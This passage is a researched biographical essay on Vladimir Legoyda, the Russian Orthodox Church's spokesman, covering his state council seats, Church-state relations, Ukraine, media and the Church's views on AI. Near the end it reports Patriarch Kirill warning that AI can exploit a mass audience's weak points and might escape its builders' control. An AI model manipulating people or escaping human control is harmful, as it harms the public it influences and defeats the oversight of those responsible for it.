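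It is uncertain whether he still holds this post, since the PIR Center profile that lists it is undated. If he does, he has been acting head for seven years, which is a long time for an acting appointment, though the title sets no limit. The post is missing from his titles in a June 2024 notice on the Church's website, Patriarchia.ru, about lectures to gifted schoolchildren, and in Kommersant's birthday column of August 2026. Either list may be incomplete, however, and the biographies that call him acting head give no end date.

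### The Presidential Human Rights Council

The state began offering Legoyda seats on its councils in the same year that the Synod appointed him, which suggests that it wanted the Church's spokesman as a member at least as much as it wanted him personally. The most prominent of these councils was the Presidential Human Rights Council.

The Council advises the president. Its members, who are unpaid, can examine draft laws, visit prisons, commission expert reports and raise cases with the president when he meets them, usually once a year. They cannot overturn a verdict, stop a law or punish an official, and the authorities can ignore their recommendations. The president appoints and removes members by decree, so the Council depends on him.

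The case of Sergei Magnitsky shows both the Council's access to the president and the limits of its influence. Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of a huge fraud, died in a Moscow jail in November 2009. In July 2011 the Council reported to President Medvedev that the jail had denied Magnitsky proper medical care and that guards had probably beaten him shortly before he died. Private campaigners could hardly have presented such findings to the president in person. But no official went to prison for the death, and in 2013 a Moscow court posthumously convicted Magnitsky of tax evasion.

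Biographies of Legoyda usually date his membership of the Council from 2009 to 2015, which would cover this whole period. They cite no presidential decree for either date, so these dates are less secure than those of his Church posts, which are recorded in the Synod's decisions. They also credit him with no report, proposal or dissent at the Council. A member can do useful work there without leaving a public trace, but on this evidence the seat shows his standing and not what he did for human rights.

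### The Church's teaching on rights

Legoyda had worked on human rights before he joined the Council, though from a very different starting point. From 2006 to 2008 he belonged to the group that drafted *The Russian Orthodox Church's Basic Teaching on Human Dignity, Freedom and Rights*, which the Church's bishops adopted in June 2008. Kirill, then a metropolitan, led the drafting, so he had a chance to see Legoyda at work before giving him a department. This does not prove that the drafting work led to the appointment. The group wrote the text collectively, and it is not known which parts, if any, Legoyda wrote.

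The bishops start from the belief that God made every human being in his image, which gives each person a dignity that others must respect. They add that a person keeps and increases this dignity by living morally, and that sin darkens it. They similarly distinguish the ability to choose from freedom from evil, which a person can lose by choosing badly, much as an addict's free choices leave him less free. In their view, modern human rights protect the ability to choose but increasingly neglect freedom from evil. They conclude that the law should keep rights in harmony with morality, and that nobody should set individual rights against the interests of family, community and homeland.

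The bishops do defend the right to life, freedom of conscience, and political and social rights, and they want the Church to speak up for people whose rights are violated. The difficulty is who decides when a right conflicts with morality. Article 2 of the Russian constitution calls the human being and his rights and freedoms the supreme value, whereas the bishops say that rights cannot stand above the values of the spiritual world. A believer can hold both views by reading the constitution as a rule for the state and the teaching as a rule for the conscience. But the bishops also meant their principles to guide legislation, so the two can conflict in law, for example over art that believers find blasphemous.

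In 2009, a group of European Protestant churches objected that human dignity does not depend on how a person behaves. The objection is strong because rights matter most to people whom others think immoral. A defender can answer that the bishops never say a sinner forfeits his rights, and are describing how people ought to use their freedom. That is a fair reading of much of the text, but it fits less well with the claim that a person must live morally to preserve his dignity, since the bishops also treat dignity as the foundation of rights.

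### The Civic Chamber and other bodies

The Civic Chamber, created by a federal law in 2005, is meant to represent the public in its dealings with the state. Its members comment on draft laws and officials' work but, like the Human Rights Council, can only make recommendations. The president chooses some of the members, who then help select the rest. Legoyda first sat in the Chamber from 2009 to 2012, on the commission for communications, information policy and freedom of speech in the media. He thus advised on press freedom while his Church office was drawing up a list of approved publications, though the two roles do not strictly conflict, since a church may choose what it sells.

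Legoyda also joined the Justice Ministry's public council in 2009. In 2011 he became a trustee of the Safe Internet League, a private, state-allied body that campaigned for the law under which Russia has kept a blacklist of banned websites since 2012. In 2012 he joined the public council of the president's commissioner for children's rights and the council of the new Public Television of Russia. Biographies give start dates for these four posts but no end dates, so he may no longer hold them all.

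He returned to the Civic Chamber after his first term, although some biographies record no membership after 2012. Patriarchia.ru described him as a member in June 2024. Members serve for three years and a new term began in 2023, so he must have sat in the Chamber of 2023–2026. It is unclear whether he had also returned for an earlier term. A profile by FederalPress, a Russian news agency, still described him as a member in June 2026, but the term was then about to end, so the profile does not show whether he has a seat in the next Chamber.

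## What he says as Church spokesman

Legoyda, who has sat on many state councils, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in March 2021 that the Church had never in its history been so free from the state. According to Orthodoxia News Agency's *The Church should compare her life with Christ and the Gospel* (2021), he said he was repeating the words of Patriarch Kirill. In the summer of 2022 he made much the same claim to Literaturnaya Gazeta without mentioning Kirill. He added that Church and state in Russia cannot exist without each other, "as it seems to me".

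Phrases like this usually show whose view Legoyda is giving. He names the Patriarch when he reports him, says "the Church" or "we" when he states policy, and uses "I think" or "in my view" for himself. Headlines often omit this distinction. In November 2026, when he described Kirill's interest in artificial intelligence, Kommersant's headline attributed the remark to the Russian Orthodox Church.

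### Church and state

Legoyda calls the relationship between Church and state *sorabotnichestvo*, translated as "cooperation" or "collaboration". The word means working alongside someone, and the Russian Bible uses a related word where Saint Paul calls himself and his companions God's fellow workers. Legoyda told Literaturnaya Gazeta that "we" call it this, so it is the Church's term and not his own. He said the state helps the Church but does not interfere in its internal life. In his view, no earlier ruler left the Church alone in this way, including Prince Vladimir in the tenth century, Ivan the Terrible and Peter the Great.

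The comparison is easy to defend because earlier governments treated the Church so badly. Peter abolished the patriarchate and put the Church under a synod with a lay supervisor. The Soviet state treated the Church far worse. In *Russian Orthodoxy and Politics in the Putin Era*, the historian Freeze (2017) notes that the state had closed 99 per cent of the country's churches by 1939, and that Kirill's father and grandfather, both priests, suffered repression.

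Legoyda's best recent example is the division of dioceses. A large region might have 300 parishes and one bishop, who could not visit them all in five years. Kirill's reform put three bishops in such a region. Legoyda said governors found this inconvenient because they now had to deal with three bishops instead of one, but the Church followed its own logic. Freeze calculates that Kirill created about 17 dioceses a year, compared with 4.5 under his predecessor, Aleksii II, so any objections from governors did not stop him.

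Scholars who describe close political ties between Church and state mostly describe dependence or shared aims, rather than the Kremlin managing the Church. The political scientist John Anderson argued in 2007 that the two had an "asymmetric symphonia" under Putin, a partnership in which the state was clearly the senior partner. In *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019), Dmitry Adamsky showed how far the clergy had become part of military life, with priests serving in the nuclear forces and patron saints for their different branches. Both could be true without any official choosing a bishop or correcting a sermon, because a church can run its own affairs and still depend on the state for money and access, or simply want the same things. Legoyda's argument answers only the charge that the Kremlin manages the Church.

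Freeze offers him a better defence. He thinks that recent scholarship too often confuses rhetoric with policy, and that Kirill speaks for the Church's interests, not the state's. He also points to the Church's social teaching of 2000, drafted under Kirill, under which believers should resist peacefully if the state violates a Christian principle. In an MGIMO journal, Eyriyan (2025) argues in *Кесарю — кесарево…?* that the Church's wish to support state and society makes its relationship with them look more political than it is.

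The Church and the state disagree about abortion. In a May 2026 TASS interview, published in English by OrthoChristian as *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*, Legoyda said the Church still wanted the government to remove abortion from compulsory medical insurance. He was plainly stating Church policy, and he called the negotiation complex. Chaplin had complained in 2015 that the Church was not pressing hard enough for this. More than a decade later, the Church has still not secured the change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Church and state have merged, but also shows that the state makes the decision.

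The war in Ukraine is a harder test for Legoyda, by a standard he set himself in the 2021 interview. Discussing that winter's unauthorised protests, he said that people who wanted the Church to criticise the authorities were really asking it to take a political side, Orthodoxia News Agency reported. He said that being "against" or "for" is not Church dogma, that the Church should measure itself by the Gospel, and that Christ's call is to be a peacemaker.

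Kirill has since firmly supported the war. In September 2022 he preached that a soldier who dies doing his duty washes away all his sins. In January 2024 a Church court in Moscow stripped a well-known priest, Alexei Uminsky, of his orders because he would not read the Patriarch's prayer for victory. In March the World Russian People's Council, which Kirill heads, declared the war in Ukraine a holy one. No official had to interfere for this to happen. If Legoyda is right that the Kremlin doesn't meddle in the Church, then the Church made these choices freely, and the Patriarchate is more responsible for them.

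Legoyda also applies the principle of non-interference abroad. In November 2025 a reporter asked him about Armenia, whose government had arrested several senior clergymen and accused some of them of plotting against it. In Alpha News' *Government interference in religious life is unacceptable and destructive* (2025), he replied that, in his view, using force against priests and bishops is unacceptable and hurts the authorities most of all. He called the examples in several post-Soviet countries tragic. Russia seems to be another example, as it has imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses since banning their organisation in 2017.

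He is also confident about how many people the Church speaks for. In a TASS interview of 29 November 2026, reprinted by the Orthodox broadcaster Radonezh (2026), he said the share of Russians who call themselves Orthodox hardly changes but the share who live a church life is growing steadily. He gave no figures, and based this on a service the previous Sunday, where he saw at least as many men as women and more people under 35 than over it. In the surveys that Freeze collected, 72 per cent of Russians called themselves Orthodox in 2008, but only 7 per cent regularly went to church. Those surveys are too old, and a single Moscow congregation is too small a sample, to show whether Legoyda is right about the trend.

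### Ukraine

Ukraine has two large Orthodox churches. The Moscow Patriarchate calls the Ukrainian Orthodox Church, which was long part of it, the "canonical" one. The newer Orthodox Church of Ukraine is independent of Moscow, and the Patriarch of Constantinople recognised it in 2019. Legoyda speaks for the Moscow Patriarchate in this dispute, but he expressed several views in the 2022 interview that were clearly his own.

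Literaturnaya Gazeta asked him what had happened to Ukraine in the past eight years. He called it a tragedy and said it is always terrible when people die in fighting. The word "tragedy" covers everything since 2014 and does not indicate who was to blame for the invasion. By then it was an offence in Russia to "discredit" the armed forces, so he had little room to say more, and it is impossible to know whether he wanted to.

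Legoyda rejected the view that "they are bad and we are good". He said Russians bear full responsibility for what happened to Ukraine, though he seems to have meant that they had neglected it. In his view, Russia's Western "partners" had worked hard there, while Russians relied too much on the two peoples being brothers. He described Ukrainian school textbooks from the Donbas as hair-raising. But he found it hard to bear when Russians criticised the other side and then did the same, and he said some of them breathed hatred in their patriotic fervour. He asked how anyone in their right mind could propose using tactical nuclear weapons.

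Here he disagreed with outspoken people on his own side, which went beyond what his job required. He disagreed more gently with Alexander Khodakovsky, a commander of pro-Russian forces in Donetsk, who had told him that God sends trials to tear people out of their comfort. Legoyda objected that some people had lived comfortably and honestly, gone to church and given to charity, and asked why they should be torn out of that life. Khodakovsky replied that perhaps their lives had not been comfortable for them.

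Legoyda kept to the official line on Church unity. He blamed the split on politicians who wanted to use religion for political advantage and on the ambition of Filaret Denysenko, who set up a separate Kyiv Patriarchate after failing to become Patriarch of Moscow. He said the government in Kyiv wanted church borders to match state borders, although the Russian Church is present in 16 countries and is not the church of the Russian Federation. In his view, only the Church itself may raise the question of independence. He pointed out that nobody had used the word "autocephaly", the term for an Orthodox church's full independence, at the Ukrainian Orthodox Church's council in Kyiv on 27 May 2022.

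That is accurate about the word, but it gives a misleading picture of the council, which declared the Ukrainian Orthodox Church fully self-sufficient and independent and openly disagreed with Kirill's position on the war. A reader of the interview would learn only that the Ukrainian bishops had not asked to leave.

When the European Union had just proposed sanctions against Patriarch Kirill, Legoyda defended him mostly with stories. He recalled that when Kirill's school told him to join the Pioneers, the Soviet children's organisation, Kirill agreed on condition that he could wear the red scarf to church, and the school left him alone. Legoyda said he had seen no reaction from Kirill to the sanctions, only concern for parishes abroad. He also described protesters near Kyiv in 2009 who held up placards against "the Moscow priest" and dropped them after Kirill stopped the car and blessed them.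 Legoyda said somebody had paid the protesters 300 hryvnias each but did not say how he knew.

He also reported on the Church's work for refugees, saying it had housed them in 53 of its institutions in Russia, Germany and Ukraine, sent 1,800 tonnes of aid and collected more than 220 million roubles by 28 June 2022. The remark that affected him most came from a refugee girl, who told a bishop she needed friends, not dolls.

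By November 2026 his tone was much harsher. TASS asked him about a letter in which members of the US Congress called on President Volodymyr Zelensky to stop persecuting the Ukrainian Orthodox Church. In the text that Radonezh reprinted, Legoyda said that priests, bishops and believers faced persecution in the literal sense, and that Ukrainian officials had written their names in the book of persecutors next to those of the Soviet period. This position was Church policy, though some of the rhetoric was his own. He said the Russian Church had been saying this for years and that Kirill had personally appealed to international organisations and religious leaders many times.

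The Ukrainian government cites national security. A law Zelensky signed in August 2024 bans the Russian Orthodox Church in Ukraine on the grounds that it serves the aggressor state and supports the war. It also lets a court dissolve a Ukrainian religious organisation that keeps its ties to Moscow. In 2025 the state agency for religious affairs found that the Ukrainian Orthodox Church's Kyiv headquarters still had such ties, and went to court. Officials say they are acting against ties with an enemy institution, not anyone's faith, since parishes may worship as before once they break those ties. They also cite criminal cases in which the security service accused individual priests of helping Russian forces or justifying the invasion.

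Legoyda's complaint has some support from people who do not share his politics. Human Rights Watch and United Nations monitors both criticised the law as too broad, because it can punish a whole church for what some of its clergy did. Their objection is serious, but it does not support the Soviet comparison, since Soviet officials closed churches to end religion, and Ukraine has a large legal Orthodox church besides the one in court.

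Critics of the Patriarchate reply that it helped to create the danger it now protests about. In March 2022 more than a thousand Orthodox scholars and clergy signed a declaration condemning the idea of a "Russian world" as a heresy used to justify the invasion. The idea holds that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians form a single spiritual community with its centre in Moscow. Moscow's insistence on unity also harms the people Legoyda wants to defend. The Ukrainian Orthodox Church tells the courts that it left the Patriarchate in 2022, and Kyiv's lawyers can use Legoyda's words against it whenever he describes the two as one Church.

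### Short videos, blogging priests and bans

Legoyda is less guarded about media, his own trade. In July 2026 he joked to the online channel Solovyov Live that if the Church does not keep up with the times, so much the worse for the times, but added that it makes little sense to address people in a language they do not understand. He said religion, with all its theology and history, could probably use TikTok as a way into something more complex, but he did not see how anyone could discuss serious matters there, religious or otherwise. This was a personal opinion, and it is close to *Foma*'s approach to doubters.

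*Если церковь не меняется вместе с миром* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's Vesti, reversed the joke in its headline to mean that it is bad for the world if the Church does not change with it. Legoyda had meant nearly the opposite. The article also reports that he had recently asked journalists to avoid distortion and sensationalism in headlines about the Church.

In a second report from the same conversation, Vesti quotes him on priests who blog, some of whom have more than a million followers. He said blogging is a greater test for a priest than for other people because a priest can never stop being one, yet some get upset over a missing "like". He and his colleagues sometimes speak to them very harshly. This is partly policy, as his department has a council of priest-bloggers, set up with Kirill's blessing. He told TASS in May that the Patriarch had met the council's members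 and warned them not to turn into bloggers with other, mainly material, goals. Some of the priests admitted to Legoyda that they filmed certain videos with an enthusiasm he thought bordered on another profession.

In the same interview, he told TASS that the media had died as a source of facts, though he said he was being polemical. He meant that news now travels too fast for anyone to check it, so the job of checking has passed to the reader. That is an odd burden to place on readers, who have less time and fewer contacts than reporters do. Legoyda did say that honest journalists still check. He also said that a priest has to assume someone in the congregation is filming the sermon.

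Legoyda doubts that bans are enough on their own. In November, TASS asked him about a bill, passed by the State Duma at its first reading, that would fine online cinemas for films that discredit traditional values. One deputy had named *Pretty Woman* as an example. Legoyda said that the line between showing a sin and promoting it is often a matter of common sense. He accepted that some bans are unavoidable, but was "firmly convinced" that bans alone cannot change anything and that education matters far more. His comments in 2022 are compatible with this but put more weight on limits. He argued then that a culture is defined by where it sets its limits and that people soon go too far if the state sets none.

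Legoyda does not blame the West for everything, and said in May that he worried more about the films and series that Russians make themselves. He admitted to watching a series about a policeman when he is too tired for anything else, and complained that the hero has a new girlfriend in every episode.

### Artificial intelligence

Legoyda's view of AI comes from a general view of technology he set out ten years earlier. In a talk at a school on global security in October 2016, published as *Может ли технология быть безнравственной* (2016), he argued that Christianity treats a wheel, an aeroplane and a social network alike. Adam and Eve could not have survived outside Eden without tools, so technology belongs to human life after the Fall. Like a knife, which can cut bread or kill a man, a technology is neither good nor evil in itself, and what matters is whether people use or abuse it.

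He admitted that not all Orthodox theologians agree. The Greek metropolitan John Zizioulas thought that some modern information technologies are inherently unfit for any good purpose. Legoyda worried about online anonymity, which lets people do shameful things without feeling shame, and about transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings by technical means. He did not object to an artificial arm for someone who has lost one, but he thought that people who want to create a different kind of human are claiming the role of the Creator.

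The Church has applied the same test to digital identification. Legoyda said in 2016 that a citizen's reasons for keeping a paper passport do not matter to the Church, as long as the state guarantees that he loses no rights by doing so. In April 2021 Orthodoxia News Agency carried a policy statement in which he called for a balanced approach to digital identification systems and said that the authorities were listening.

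Legoyda discussed religious uses of AI in the TASS interview of May 2026, which www1.ru's *Neural networks will not replace a priest* (2026) reported on 31 May. He said a priest may use AI to find material for a sermon, as he may use a search engine, but has to preach from the heart. Some seminaries use it in class so that students can feel the difference. He also accepted AI for educational videos, but not for anything to do with the sacraments, and he called confessing to an electronic assistant completely unacceptable.

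He did not explain why, perhaps because the reason is obvious to an Orthodox believer. Father Fyodor Lukyanov, who chairs the Patriarch's commission on the family, explained in September that confession is a sacrament and requires a priest, as Safina (2026) reported for Regions.ru. By that reasoning, even a machine that gave wise advice and kept confessions private would be unacceptable, because it is not ordained.

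Legoyda also mentioned a joke video in which someone asks an AI-generated priest which hymns not to sing at a funeral. The priest answers, "Call me with you", the title of a famous Russian pop song. Legoyda was not quite ready to call this religious content. He said that adults should limit young children's use of such technology, but that he disliked alarmist talk of bans without serious research.

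His deputy, Vakhtang Kipshidze, made a different distinction. He told the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) in July that the Church sees no threat in principle in AI as a tool that people use responsibly, but sees danger in treating it as a person. He said that some people already worship AI as a quasi-religious superintelligence, and that this degrades both them and society. His view is broadly consistent with Legoyda's knife comparison, since both men place the fault with the user.

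Kirill sounded far more alarmed that autumn. On 20 November Vedomosti (2026) reported his warning that AI can find the weak points of a mass audience and use them to influence people. Six days later he told the World Russian People's Council that AI is more powerful than nuclear energy. According to Kommersant, he said that its development makes the apocalyptic prophecies seem closer and that the scientists who build it fear losing control of it. He argued that people can keep it in check only through will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of preserving these. Govorit Moskva quotes him as blaming a world of unrestrained consumption for eroding both. Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026) reports that he also said Russia has a special mission because its people combine advanced science with deep faith.

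Kirill still allowed that AI can do good as well as harm, so he did not go as far as Zizioulas. But the comparison with a knife no longer works, because nobody fears that a knife will escape control. If AI might, it is not enough to ask whether its user means well. Legoyda's scheme was made for tools that do nothing until someone uses them. The Church may yet produce a fuller answer. The Supreme Church Council, whose secretary is Legoyda, had a report on the challenges of AI on its agenda in June 2025, according to the Moscow Patriarchate's *Le patriarche Cyrille préside une séance du Haut-Conseil ecclésiastique* (2025). In January 2027 the Church will devote its annual Christmas Readings, a large educational conference, to humanity and modern technology.

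TASS published its second interview with Legoyda three days after Kirill's speech. Asked whether the Patriarch used AI himself, Legoyda did not quite answer. He said that Kirill naturally uses modern technology when he needs to and understands the field very well. As proof he described a recent meeting with German Gref, the head of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. According to Legoyda, Gref and his colleague Alexander Vedyakhin said afterwards that Kirill's grasp of the finer points had surprised them. The praise came from Kirill's guests and was relayed by his own spokesman, who did not say which finer points they meant.

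The interviewer then asked which sins of the digital age Dante would put in his hell today. Legoyda suggested purgatory instead, for people who hand all their own tasks to AI and do not want to use their minds. This is a milder punishment, because in Dante everyone in purgatory eventually leaves it. Legoyda said "I think" and "perhaps", and he was playing along with the question, since the Orthodox Church does not teach the Catholic doctrine of purgatory. His answer reflected a worry Kirill had raised in his speech, that AI frees people from the need to think and to take responsibility.
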